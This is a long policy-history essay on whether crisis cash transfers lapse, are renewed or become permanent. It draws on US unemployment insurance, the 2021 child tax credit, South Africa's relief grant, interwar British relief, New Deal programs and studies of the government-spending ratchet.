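# How Crisis Transfer Programs Persist or Lapse, and What That Predicts for AI Displacement

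## Emergency income support and the ways it can end

Governments often pay people directly when a depression, recession, war or pandemic cuts off their earnings. Legislators usually present the money as temporary. The programs vary a good deal in what happens afterward, even when they began in the same crisis.

In July 2021 the United States government began paying parents up to $300 a month per child. The payments reached 39 million households, according to Brookings' *What is the child tax credit*, but stopped at the end of that year, when the law behind them expired. In April 2020 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, announced a six-month grant of 350 rand a month for unemployed people with no other state support (*Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa on further economic and social measures*). About 8 million people still receive the grant, and the government has extended it to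 March 2028, according to Damons (2026), *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

Both are emergency transfers, meaning cash or near-cash, such as food vouchers, that households receive under a law passed in response to a crisis. The term excludes much of what governments do in the same weeks. The South African package, for example, also included a R200 billion loan guarantee scheme for businesses, four times the R50 billion that Ramaphosa set aside for hunger and distress. The politics of loan guarantees and tax holidays are different, and the question here is what happens to the money that goes to people.

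An emergency transfer can have four outcomes. One is a lapse, in which the program ends and nothing comparable replaces it, as happened with the American child payments.

A renewal means that a new law or decree moves the end date while the program stays formally temporary. South Africa's grant is still in this category after six years. Damons reported that Brenda Sibeko, a senior official in the Department of Social Development, told Parliament in November 2026 that annual allocations fund the grant and that a permanent policy would need a permanent place in the national budget. The president had said in February that the grant would become permanent. The finance minister's October budget statement extended it by one year and did not mention that promise, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026).

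Conversion means that the program, or a successor built on it, becomes permanent law. The American Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners, is the standard example. Congress enacted it in 1975 as a modest temporary measure, and it is now one of the largest federal programs that give cash to low-income working families (National Academies, *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty*, 2026).

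Residue is a smaller permanent change that remains after the main program lapses. Congress paid for extra weeks of unemployment benefits in the recessions of 1958 and 1961 and let both programs end. In 1970 it enacted a permanent program that adds weeks only when unemployment is high. Residue seems the better label for this program because it came eight years after the second one stopped and pays nothing most of the time, though one could call it a conversion because it does the same job as the earlier programs. Some other cases are about as hard to classify.

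### What happens if nobody acts

The wording of a law determines what happens to a program when legislators do nothing, which is the easiest thing for them to do. Three legal forms matter.

A sunset date is a date in the law on which the program ends unless legislators act. Under permanent authority, the program runs until legislators repeal or change it. A trigger is a rule in permanent law that starts or stops benefits when a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, crosses a set level. For the American federal government, the three work out like this:

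| Legal form | If nobody acts | Who must act to keep payments going | Who must act to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | Payments end on the date | Both houses of Congress and the president | Nobody |
| Permanent authority | Payments continue | Nobody, if the law also supplies the money | Both houses of Congress and the president |
| Trigger | Payments start and stop with the statistic | Nobody while the statistic stays high; Congress once it falls | Nobody once the statistic falls; Congress before then |

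*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they continue if the legislature does nothing. Passing any law takes so much time and bargaining, however, that repealing a permanent law is much harder than letting a temporary one run out. When the first Congress debated a tax on imports, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. When an emergency transfer program has an end date, the president or a single house can instead end it by not renewing it, although Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each house.

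Representative Rosa DeLauro, who had campaigned for a larger child credit for two decades, told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that the child payments had no time to take root: "You need permanence at the outset." She may be right, but Gersen notes that temporary laws may be easier to enact than permanent ones, so a program whose backers insist on permanence may never start. A simple comparison of survival rates between temporary and permanent programs will also mislead, because legislators are more likely to attach a sunset date to a program that lacks lasting support. Some of those programs would have ended early even without a sunset date.

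Permanent authority protects a program from ending better than from shrinking. *Current Status of Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits* (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2021) reports that every American state offered at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits until 2011 and that ten had cut their maximum by March 2021, though three of the ten had gone back to 26 weeks for the pandemic.

### The three layers of American unemployment benefits

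American unemployment benefits use all three legal forms at once, so they are the most useful system to understand before looking at the historical record.

The bottom layer is regular unemployment insurance, which dates from the Social Security Act of 1935. Each state runs its own program within federal limits and funds benefits with a tax on employers. Workers who lose a covered job through no fault of their own and have earned enough recently receive a weekly check. Most states replace about half of previous wages, up to a ceiling that in July 2025 ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. The self-employed, including many gig workers, generally get nothing.

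The Unemployment Compensation program is permanently authorized and always running. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), about 1.9 million people claimed benefits in an average week of fiscal year 2025. The average check was $464, and the average claim lasted 15.4 weeks.

Extended Benefits, created in 1970, is the middle layer. When a state's unemployment meets the trigger, people who have used up their regular benefit can draw the same weekly amount for up to 13 more weeks, or 20 if unemployment is very high. The federal government and the state normally split the cost. The trigger depends on whether unemployment is rising as well as whether it is high, and Whittaker and Isaacs observe that Congress set the required version too high for most states to reach in most recessions. When a state drops below the trigger, everyone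 there loses the benefit at once, including people partway through their weeks.

The top layer consists of temporary programs that Congress passes during recessions. It has passed nine, in 1958, 1961, 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. Each had an expiration date, which Congress often moved, and offered between 6 and 53 extra weeks of benefits. In 2020 Congress went further than before by adding a flat weekly supplement and covering people whom regular insurance leaves out.

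A worker in a typical state who loses a job in a good year can draw up to 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. In a severe recession, the same worker might also get Extended Benefits, which start without a new vote if the state meets the trigger, and whatever else Congress has voted to add by then.

### Program, spending and recipient

Asking whether a program persisted involves at least three questions, because a program can remain in law while paying nobody, and total spending can hold up while particular families lose most of their support.

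Extended Benefits, in force continuously since 1970, is the clearest example of a program that remains law but pays no benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, no state has paid it for any week of unemployment since April 9, 2022. The temporary pandemic unemployment programs kept paying after their authority expired in September 2021. States were still settling old claims four years later and paid out about $0.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, so judging by spending alone would date the end of those programs several years too late.

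Whether the child payments persisted depends on the family. The expansion lapsed, but the older child tax credit beneath it did not, and Congress permanently raised its maximum to $2,200 per child in 2025. Inflation-adjusted payments through the credit rose from about $23 billion in 1998 to $118 billion in 2022, the year after the expansion ended (McDermott, *The Child Tax Credit*, 2025). The child payments therefore appear to have persisted when measured by total federal spending.

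Now take a single parent with one child under six and one older child. The National Academies worked out the credit for such a family under the ordinary rules and under the 2021 rules:

| Annual earnings | Ordinary rules | 2021 rules | Yearly loss when the 2021 rules ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $1,725 | $6,600 | $4,875 |
| $56,000 | $4,000 | $6,600 | $2,600 |

The poorer family lost about 35 percent of its annual earnings, and the better-off family lost less than 5 percent. For the poorer family, the program effectively ended, regardless of how the total changed.

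Renewal can also hide losses to recipients. Congress amended the emergency unemployment program of 1991 to 1994 five times in two and a half years. *Temporary Programs to Extend Unemployment Compensation* (Lake, 2003) reports that 5 million people exhausted their benefits under the program over the same period. South Africa's relief grant has continued, but its monthly amount has risen by less than 6 percent since 2020. In February 2026 the Treasury raised the old age grant from R2,315 to R2,400 but kept the relief grant at R370, according to SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026).

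The four outcomes describe only the program, so spending and the recipient's position need separate notes. Where the three differ, the recipient's position seems the most relevant to what a displaced worker could count on.

### Survivorship bias

Some government programs do end, but many people believe that none do, partly because they mostly see the ones that last. Social Security is familiar, but hardly anyone remembers the Emergency Unemployment Compensation Act of 1971, which paid extra weeks of benefits until March 1973. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik described this as survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

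This bias has affected scholarship too. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study looked at 421 federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. But an agency that began in 1935 and closed in 1946 would appear in neither year, so the sample favored durable agencies. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) instead followed every agency he could find in the government's manual from 1946 on, regardless of when it began. By the end of 1997, 251 of those 426 agencies, or about 59%, had ended.

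That result does not apply directly to cash benefits, because a benefit can continue after the office that pays it closes. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and function, even if some of its staff and duties moved elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, a new board took over its remaining work.

The political scientists William Howell and Christopher Berry examined all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and outright eliminations, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Drawing on this line of research, Patashnik put the risk of substantial change or termination at four to five percent a year during a program's first decade. Over ten years, that compounds to between a third and two fifths of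 programs. Programs are therefore not immortal, but most get through their first decade intact. These figures cover programs of every kind, many with no end date, so one would expect emergency transfers to survive intact less often.

A study can avoid the bias by listing every program that legislators enacted in response to a crisis before asking which ones lasted. The list of temporary American unemployment extensions is short enough to check in full, and all nine programs have ended.

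### Five features to compare

Five features of each case help explain why some programs lapsed and others did not, which a count of outcomes cannot do. They can be determined for cases as different as interwar Britain and pandemic South Africa.

- The legal default: whether the law had a sunset date, permanent authority or a trigger, and whose agreement a renewal required.
- Funding. A payroll tax that already exists is a different thing from general revenue or borrowing. For the 1961 extension Congress advanced the money and then doubled the federal unemployment tax on employers for 1962 to recover it, so the bill was visible and had an end. In South Africa the Treasury's doubts about long-term cost are one of the obstacles between renewal and conversion.
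- Who received it, how many they were, and whether they were still receiving it when the decision came. Parents can draw a child benefit for many years. The average regular unemployment claim lasts less than four months, which means that most of the people on the rolls when a program comes up for renewal are probably not the people who were there when it began.
- Conditions at the time of renewal, above all unemployment. Congress has tended to expand temporary benefits in a slump and shrink them as the labor market recovers.
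- Who held power then. Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination rises when its opponents win control of Congress or the White House, and Howell and Berry found more program cuts and eliminations when control of Congress changed hands.

The legal default also affects how much the other features matter. When a program has a sunset date, the state of the economy and the balance of parties matter most as that date arrives, and the drafters chose it mid-crisis without knowing what either would be. Opponents of a program with permanent authority can wait years for a better moment to end it, but they then need the support of both houses and the president at the same time.

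## Relief between the wars in Britain and the United States, 1918 to 1943

In November 1918, the month of the armistice, the British government expected more than a million workers to need new occupations. The 1911 unemployment insurance scheme could not support them all. It covered about four million people, less than a third of industrial workers, and paid seven shillings a week. So the government improvised an "out-of-work donation," a weekly Treasury payment that required no past contributions, and set its first end date that month. The donation began at 24 shillings for men and rose to 29 within weeks, according to Haack's history of the British scheme, *From Conception to Revolution* (1990).

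Ministers said they were sparing soldiers and war workers from destitution. Wal Hannington, the communist who led the unemployed workers' movement between the wars, claimed ministers feared a revolt. Haack thinks Hannington exaggerated but was partly right.

The government planned to pay civilians for six months and ex-servicemen for a year. It extended the donation four times, mostly on narrower terms, as Morley's detailed but hostile *Unemployment Relief in Great Britain* (1924) shows. More than a million people were drawing it in May 1919. Civilians lost it that November, during a short boom, and those outside the insurance scheme had nothing comparable for a year. Ex-servicemen kept it until March 1921. According to Hansard (1926), the official record of Parliament, the donation cost £62.4 million and reached about 5 million people.

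### How renewal became conversion in Britain

Four weeks before the ex-servicemen's donation ended, a replacement began within the insurance scheme. The Unemployment Insurance Act of 1920 had extended insurance to about 12 million workers, but it allowed only one week of benefit for every six contributions, up to 15 weeks a year. The act took effect in November 1920, just as a deep slump began, and many workers lost their jobs before they had contributed enough to claim. In March 1921 Parliament therefore created "uncovenanted" benefit, which paid insured workers more than their contributions had earned.

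Parliament allowed 16 weeks of this benefit in each of two "special periods" of eight months. The plan assumed that unemployment would average no more than 9.5 percent. Unemployment had already reached that level when ministers introduced the bill, and by the end of May it stood at 17.3 percent. In July Parliament added six weeks to each period. In April 1922 it cut the second period short and opened a third, and three months later it lengthened benefits in the third. By March 1923 a claimant could draw 44 weeks of benefit in a 50-week period.

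Local poor relief explains part of this. The April 1922 act made claimants wait five weeks between spells of benefit. Before anyone had served out a full five-week gap, the government realized that the wait would push claimants onto local relief, and in July Parliament cut it to one week. The insurance label also helped, because ministers could treat the extra payments as advances that the fund would recover when trade revived. The Ministry of Labour later conceded that these "uncovenanted" payments made up more than half of the £128 million paid by June 1923. The insurance fund borrowed from the Treasury to cover the shortfall, and Parliament raised its borrowing limit from £3 million before the slump to £90 million in 1931.

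In November 1921 Parliament added a six-month grant of five shillings a week for an unemployed man's wife and one shilling for each child. It paid for the grant by charging every insured worker and employer a little extra, and by the following April these charges had raised £1.1 million more than the grant cost. Parliament made the grant permanent in 1923.

The main benefit took another decade and several names:

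| From | Payment | Source of money | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1918 | Out-of-work donation | Treasury | Temporary |
| March 1921 | Uncovenanted benefit, called extended benefit from 1924 | Insurance fund, with Treasury loans | Temporary |
| April 1928 | Transitional benefit | Insurance fund, then the Treasury | Temporary |
| November 1931 | Transitional payments, with a means test | Treasury | Temporary |
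| January 1935 | Unemployment assistance, with a means test | Treasury | Permanent |

In 1924 the first Labour government made the extra weeks of benefit a right instead of a grant at the minister's discretion. Transitional benefit, which Parliament created in 1927, was supposed to last about a year while unemployment came down. But unemployment never fell below a million for the rest of the interwar period, so at every end date many people were about to lose their income.

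How transitional benefit was funded also mattered. The Conservative government of the 1920s charged it to the insurance fund, where the cost appeared as debt. The Labour government that followed moved it into the budget, according to Hansard's *Financial commitments*, where anyone looking for savings could see it. The yearly charge to the Treasury then rose from £4 million in 1929–30 to an estimated £41.75 million in 1932–33 (Hansard (1932)).

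In August 1931, during a financial crisis, the Labour cabinet split over a 10 percent cut in unemployment benefit. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, formed a coalition with the opposition. The new government made the cut, limited insurance benefit to 26 weeks, and applied a household means test to the transitional payments for people who had used up those weeks. According to Hansard (1934), the government spent about £21 million a year less on transitional payments than it would have spent on full benefit for everyone at the old rates. Actual spending in the first year was £46.9 million, so although the program was formally renewed, claimants as a group lost something like 30 percent of what they would have received at full benefit.

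Parliament kept passing temporary acts, although the minister who introduced the 1932 extension hoped it would be the last. In March 1933 the Minister of Labour, Henry Betterton, told the Commons that it had to legislate again before the end of June because the existing act was about to expire (Hansard (1933)). That November he presented a permanent scheme as the logical development of earlier policy, according to British Official Wireless' *New Legislation*.

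The resulting Unemployment Act of 1934 kept insurance for short spells out of work. For people who had exhausted it, the act created the Unemployment Assistance Board, a national agency with no end date. In January 1935 the Board took over about 800,000 applicants, or some 2.5 million people including their dependants. Spending fell only slightly, from £22.5 million in the first half of 1934 under the temporary scheme to £21.4 million in the first half of 1935 under the permanent one (Hansard (1936)). By then Parliament had reduced the cost of the payments and tightened their conditions, which probably made them easier to keep.

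### American relief and the Social Security Act

American towns and counties had traditionally looked after their own poor, mostly with grocery slips and coal orders. In July 1932 Congress offered the states $300 million in loans for relief. The states had nearly used it up when Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, according to the official history *Federal Work, Security, and Relief Programs* (Burns and Williams, 1941). In May Congress created the Federal Emergency Relief Administration (FERA) and gave it $500 million to distribute as grants. By January 1934 public relief and work programs of all kinds were supporting 28.2 million people, more than a fifth of the population.

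Roosevelt added the Civil Works Administration (CWA) in November 1933 to create jobs for the winter. He closed it the following March because he worried about the expense and about people coming to expect federal jobs. In January 1935 he told Congress that the federal government "must and shall quit this business of relief," by which he meant cash relief. FERA made its final grants for direct relief that December, as a new works program reached 3.5 million jobs (WPA (1936)). People who could work were supposed to get one of those jobs, most of which were with the Works Progress Administration (WPA). States and localities again became responsible for most people who could not work.

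| Program | Dates | People helped | Approximate cost | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERA | May 1933 to December 1935 (last direct-relief grants) | 20 million | $3 billion | Roosevelt replaced cash relief with jobs |
| CWA | November 1933 to March 1934 | 4 million at its peak | $1 billion | Expense, and fear that it would become permanent |
| WPA | July 1935 to June 1943 | 8.5 million | Over $10 billion | War production absorbed the unemployed |

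The FERA totals come from the Coalition on Human Needs, an advocacy group, and the WPA headcount comes from the WPA's *Letter of Transmittal* (1946). The CWA and WPA paid wages, which makes them borderline emergency transfers, but they belong here because their purpose was to get income to households in need. More than 90 percent of workers in the 1936 works program came from the relief rolls, according to the WPA's *The Works Program in Review* (1936).

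Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935, six weeks after the WPA's program began. It created old-age insurance, which workers and employers fund through payroll taxes and which paid its first monthly benefits in 1940. It also put a 3 percent federal payroll tax on employers and let them offset most of it if their state ran an approved unemployment insurance program, which every state soon did. The act gave the states permanent grants from general revenue for needy old people, blind people and families with dependent children.

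Britain's troubles influenced the design of the American program. According to the Social Security Administration, Congress had watched the British government stretch insurance until it was hard to tell from relief, and it wanted to avoid a "dole."

### The first food stamp plan

The Department of Agriculture began a food stamp plan in Rochester, New York, in May 1939. Farmers had crops they could not sell, and millions of families could not afford enough food. A family on relief bought orange stamps worth about what it normally spent on food. For every dollar of orange stamps, it received 50 cents in free blue stamps, which it could spend only on foods the department had declared surplus.

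The plan reached about 20 million people in nearly half of American counties, with up to 4 million enrolled at one time, and cost $262 million. The department ended it in the spring of 1943, after the war had removed the surpluses and the unemployment.

The food stamp plan lapsed for 18 years. Members of Congress kept proposing a new version, and in 1959 Congress authorized one that the Eisenhower administration never used. President Kennedy started pilot projects in 1961, and the Food Stamp Act of 1964 made the program permanent. The revival came during economic growth, with unemployment far below its 1939 level. The old plan had shown that stamps could work through ordinary grocery stores, which gave supporters a model to copy.

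### What separated the survivors from the casualties

A program's size did not ensure that it lasted. In December 1940 the federal work programs employed about 3.66 million people, while unemployment insurance paid benefits to 667,000, according to Burns and Williams. The work programs ended within three years, but unemployment insurance still exists.

Payroll contributions are the usual explanation for why these programs last, and they probably do help, since the money arrives without a yearly vote. Roosevelt reportedly told an adviser, Luther Gulick, in 1941 that because workers had paid the taxes, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped the postwar British welfare state, thought the British wanted "benefits in return for contributions, rather than free allowances from the State" (IFS's *Why has the UK's social security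 system become so means tested* (2023)). But a program can survive without contributions. The British payments that became permanent in 1934 came from general taxation and went to people whose insurance had run out. The American grants for needy old people and dependent children also came from general revenue.

Permanent authority separates the programs that lasted from those that lapsed more clearly. Congress had to vote new money for the WPA each year, while the insurance programs had no end date. But this explanation is partly circular, because legislators gave permanent authority to the programs they already meant to keep.

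The Social Security Act required states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they refused. A person who qualified for the WPA had no comparable right to a job, and the program's limited budget left many needy people to state and local relief. Because WPA jobs were not an entitlement, Congress could shrink the program without withdrawing anything it had promised to a particular person. Having a standing agency did not guarantee survival, since the WPA was a very large one and still closed.

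The work programs ended because mass unemployment did. American unemployment fell from about 15 percent in 1940 to under 2 percent in 1943. Burns and Williams noted in 1941 that about half of the 5 million households on public aid were unlikely to gain much from new jobs, because they depended on people who were too old, too young or too ill to work. Federal aid for many of those households continued after the war.

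Unemployment vanished in wartime Britain too, but the Assistance Board survived. One likely reason is that it also served poor pensioners, whose need did not depend on the labor market. Parliament gave the Board the job of topping up their incomes in 1940, under the same household means test (Social Security Administration).

### Whether the Depression caused the permanent programs

Historians disagree about how much the Depression shaped relief programs. Daniel Nelson's *Unemployment Insurance* (1969) traces the American campaign for unemployment insurance back to 1915. Wisconsin passed the first state law in January 1932, before the New Deal, and most states already had some form of pension for poor mothers. On this view, the crisis sped up plans that reformers had ready. Haack makes a similar argument about Britain, where Parliament passed nearly fifty unemployment insurance acts between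 1920 and 1939. He finds a logical pattern in the legislation from 1906 to 1945, though the acts look like haphazard reactions when the interwar years are studied alone.

Morley's book is good evidence that the Depression mattered. He had studied unemployment insurance closely, and in 1924 he wrote that it was "scarcely conceivable" that the United States would attempt a state-run version. Congress proved him wrong eleven years later. When Roosevelt took office, Wisconsin was still the only state with an unemployment insurance law, and it had not yet paid any benefits. The older plans probably supplied much of the content, but without the Depression a national program would probably have come much later, if at all.

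The Depression also shaped the design of American unemployment insurance. Katherine Baicker, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in *A Distinctive System* (1998) that the program would have looked different had Congress passed it in another decade, and they count its short benefit periods among the features that the 1930s produced. According to the Social Security Administration, the planners accepted this limit partly because they expected federal work relief to support people whose benefits ran out. Benefit periods remained short after the WPA closed in 1943, and most civilian workers who exhausted their benefits had no federal program to turn to until Congress passed the first temporary extension in 1958.

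## The ratchet hypothesis and its tests, 1961 to 2011

The British government took sixteen years to turn a temporary payment for the unemployed into a permanent one, while the American government shut the WPA once war production had absorbed the unemployed. Several theories, all versions of the ratchet hypothesis, treat the British outcome as normal because government grows in a crisis and shrinks only part of the way back afterward. Each version relies on a different mechanism, and one that explains total spending may not preserve a particular cash benefit.

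### How a crisis could leave government larger

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed the first version of the ratchet hypothesis in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They showed that British government spending rose from 9 percent of national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955, mostly in jumps. Spending peaked around wars, in 1900, 1918, 1943 and 1952. It fell after both world wars but stayed higher than it had been before them.

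Peacock and Wiseman explained the jumps with three assumptions about politics: governments like to spend more money, citizens do not like to pay more taxes, and governments have to pay some attention to citizens. In quiet times, people's idea of a tolerable tax bill hardly changes, so a government cannot raise the money for services that many of the same people want. During a major war, people accept taxes they would have refused before, and they go on accepting them when the war is over. Peacock and Wiseman compared a new tax level to a saddle, which is harder to put on a horse than to keep there. The higher revenue lets the government pay for things it already wanted to do. They called this upward shift in taxing and spending the displacement effect.

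Parliament's behavior gave them some support. When the Conservatives presented their first budget after the Second World War, taxes were far above the level of 1937, yet members argued less about the total burden than about how to share out the small gains and losses.

Wars can also raise spending more directly. In *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, the theoretical chapter of their book, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) explained that wars leave obligations such as war pensions, and that a government may take over services from private charities that it cannot easily hand back. A war can also show officials and voters problems they had overlooked, which Peacock and Wiseman called the inspection effect. For example, German bombing forced the British government to replace voluntary hospital services, and the National Health Service grew out of that.

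To test the idea, Peacock and Wiseman removed other possible causes from the figures one at a time. Growth in population and prices could not explain the steps. Neither could war debt, war pensions or peacetime defense, because the rest of the budget rose in steps too. Spending rose as a share of national product when unemployment was high, particularly in the 1930s, but they found no permanent increase that they could plausibly attribute to unemployment.

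This finding about unemployment makes it harder to use the displacement effect to predict the future of emergency transfers, since most of them respond to job loss. The finding can hold even though Parliament made British relief payments permanent in the same decade. A permanent program for the unemployed costs less as unemployment falls, so the national total can come back down while the program stays in law.

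Richard Bird argued in 1971 and 1972 that ordinary recessions could raise government's share of the economy without any change in what voters accept. Governments plan their spending in advance and adjust it slowly, so when national income falls, spending falls less or not at all. Suppose a country has an income of 1,000 and public spending of 300, or 30 percent. If income drops to 950 and spending stays at 300, the share rises to 31.6 percent. The share should fall again as income recovers, so Bird's mechanism can produce a lasting increase only if something else keeps the share from falling back.

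In 1978, James Buchanan and Richard Wagner offered a theory of why government spending rises in recessions and stays up. Keynesian economists recommended deficits in recessions and matching surpluses in booms. Buchanan and Wagner expected elected politicians to run the deficits but not the surpluses, because voters can easily see what public spending gives them but have a much less clear idea of what debt costs them. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, treat the displacement effect and the two recession theories as variants of one hypothesis. All three predict that the government's share of the economy rises in a crisis and stays up, so they are hard to tell apart in the data.

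### Higgs's five stages

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave a fuller account in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divided each episode into five stages: normal growth, a sudden expansion when the crisis hits, maturity at the new level, an incomplete retrenchment, and normal growth again. Higgs drew these stages as a line on a chart, and the invented numbers below follow a similar line. Government starts at a size of 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, and a crisis begins in year 5. The last column gives the size government would have reached without the crisis.

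| Year | Stage that ends in this year | Size with the crisis | Size without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Normal growth | 110 | 110 |
| 7 | Expansion | 200 | 115 |
| 10 | Maturity | 200 | 122 |
| 12 | Retrenchment | 150 | 127 |
| 32 | Normal growth, if 2 percent a year | 223 | 188 |
| 32 | Normal growth, if 1 percent a year | 183 | 188 |

By year 12 government has reversed more than half of its expansion, but it is still 18 percent larger than it would have been without the crisis. If it then grows by 2 percent a year, it stays 18 percent larger permanently. If it grows by only 1 percent a year, it returns to the size it would have been without the crisis in about year 29, and the crisis will have caused a long but temporary rise.

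Higgs explicitly required that, for a true ratchet, retrenchment stop above the no-crisis path and later growth keep the gap open indefinitely, or at least until the next crisis. Nobody looking at the figures in year 12 could tell which case they were in. The no-crisis path is also always a guess. Higgs raised the possibility that without crises to break down resistance, the ordinary growth of government might have gradually stopped. In that case, the last column is too high and crises matter even more than the table suggests.

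The condition is easier to apply to a single emergency benefit, because the benefit would usually not exist without the crisis. Such a benefit is a ratchet if it becomes permanent, but not if it ends after several years. South Africa's relief grant has lasted more than six years and could still become permanent or end. The condition is harder to apply to benefits that reformers might have won anyway, as some historians believe of American unemployment insurance.

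Higgs thought retrenchment stopped halfway mainly because crises changed ideology, though he accepted the usual explanation that new agencies and the people they serve fight to keep what they have. In his account, people living under controls they had feared find that elections still take place and newspapers still print, and some of them do well out of the new arrangements. Officials get better at running the controls, while hardly anyone learns how markets might have done the same job. Higgs compared this to technology, where a firm that has bought one kind of machine mostly learns how to improve that kind. He admitted that opponents of big government also learn from a crisis, and he left historians to establish which side had gained more.

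### Tests on total spending

*Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe, 1993) examined American federal spending since 1800. The raw figures seem to show four ratchets, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. Holcombe adjusted for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last, which can make a temporary jump look permanent. Only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression remained clear.

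Even these two came around the time federal spending began to grow much faster, early in the twentieth century. That makes it hard to say whether the crises raised spending permanently or happened while its growth was speeding up for other reasons. Holcombe doubted the ratchet theory and thought the more interesting puzzle was why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

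The best evidence for a ratchet in ordinary recessions comes from Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*. They used data from 1975 to 1998 for 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They compared each country's annual economic growth with its average over the period, then estimated separately how central government's share of the economy responded to good and bad years.

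In bad years, government spending as a share of GDP rose by about 1.77 percent of its level for each point of growth below average. In good years it fell by only 0.74 percent for each point above average. The difference, 1.03, measures the ratchet. A government spending 36 percent of GDP would end up spending about 36.4 percent after one year of growth a point below average and one year a point above.

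This ratchet does not build up forever, because their equation also includes a pull back toward a normal level that strengthens as spending rises. At the strength they estimated, a government spending 36 percent of GDP would lose about 15 percent of any excess each year, so half would be gone in a little over four years. New recessions add to the excess, which settles at an average of 2.1 percent of GDP. The journal version, *Cyclical ratcheting in government spending* (2004), also puts the long-run effect at about 2 percent. Average spending in these countries rose by 8.5 points between 1974 and 1998, so the ratchet accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase.

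The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for rising unemployment, which pushes up benefit payments by itself. They also found no sign that the ratchet was stronger under weak governments. When they estimated each country separately, 16 of the 22 showed a ratchet, but only three of those results were statistically significant.

Durevall and Henrekson used much longer series, from 1800 to 2006 for Sweden and 1830 to 2006 for Britain. They first plotted the government's share of the economy against its previous peak, reasoning that a displacement effect requires sharp increases that later declines do not cancel out. In Sweden only the First World War left a visible step. The Swedish share also peaked in 1982 and 1993, both times in an economic crisis, and fell afterward. The First World War left a step in Britain too, but a step after the Second World War appears only if one ignores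 the existing upward trend.

They then tested whether spending rose more in bad years than it fell in good ones. In Sweden they found no statistically significant difference in any period. In Britain between the wars they found one, with the spending share responding strongly to bad years and not at all to good ones. Parliament kept extending benefits for the unemployed in those years, so the result fits the legislative history, although the sample is very small.

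The asymmetry was even larger in Britain after 1948, and could account for close to 10 percentage points, or 70 percent, of the growth in the government's share up to 1984. But it came from spending that rose quickly in good years, while Bird, and Buchanan and Wagner, were trying to explain increases that begin in bad years.

Wagner's law, the main rival to the ratchet, did not do much better in Durevall and Henrekson's tests. It holds that government grows faster than the economy as a country gets richer. The law fit both countries from about 1860 to 1913 and from 1920 until the 1970s. After that, it fit only when the tests accounted for the number of children and old people per working-age adult. Once a state has promised schooling and pensions, its spending follows the number of people who qualify. This is a reason to expect benefits tied to a stage of life to have more lasting costs than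 benefits tied to a slump.

Other economists used figures back to 1836 to estimate when Britain's spending share had shifted, without choosing the dates in advance. They found four shifts, two of which coincided with major social upheavals. Crises do therefore shift government spending, but upheavals explain only half of the shifts in the country that inspired the theory.

### Tests on transfers alone

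All of these tests used total spending, which includes defense and roads as well as benefits. Later research on the United States looked at federal transfers separately. Roel Beetsma and colleagues reported in 2016 that transfers ratcheted upward after the Second World War. Each point cut from defense spending after the war raised transfers by more than each point added during the war had lowered them.

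Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024), in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, reran the analysis with the same data but separated years that followed strong growth from years that followed weak growth. They found the upward ratchet in booms, when the government turned defense savings into lasting increases in transfers. In slumps, transfers rose along with defense spending while revenue fell.

Their figures show what happened to household transfers around the war:

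| Year | Federal transfers as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1944 | 1.1% |
| 1946 | 5.4% |
| 1949 | 5.7% |
| 1953 | 3.4% |
| 1965 | 5.2% |

Transfers were very low during the war, so the later increase did not come from wartime benefits that outlived it. The jump in 1946 owed a lot to the G.I. Bill, which supported returning veterans. Transfers then fell part of the way back before climbing again during the growth of the 1960s. Beetsma and colleagues explained the long-run increase much as Peacock and Wiseman would have. They argued that the Depression had raised demand for redistribution, that Congress had held it back, and that the war gave the government a far larger tax system with which to meet that demand.

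I would not put too much weight on statistical results that depend on a few American wars. But they suggest that a crisis can lead to permanent transfers even if no emergency program survives, because the taxes last and a later Congress spends the revenue on something else.

### What spending totals leave out

Higgs had already answered the objection that budgets show no ratchet. He distinguished a government that spends more on its traditional tasks from one that takes on new authority over economic decisions. A government that drafts soldiers can spend less than one that hires them at market wages, even though only the draft gives the government a new power. Someone who measured only spending could wrongly conclude that the government hiring soldiers had expanded more.

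His examples are mostly laws that later governments reused. In 1917 Congress let the president restrict dealings in gold and foreign currency. Franklin Roosevelt relied on that law in 1933 when he closed the banks, the first of several steps that took the country off the gold standard. Woodrow Wilson's War Labor Board, created to settle disputes in war industries, recognized a right to join unions and bargain collectively. Congress wrote almost the same rights into law in 1933 and again in 1935, after the Supreme Court struck down the first version.

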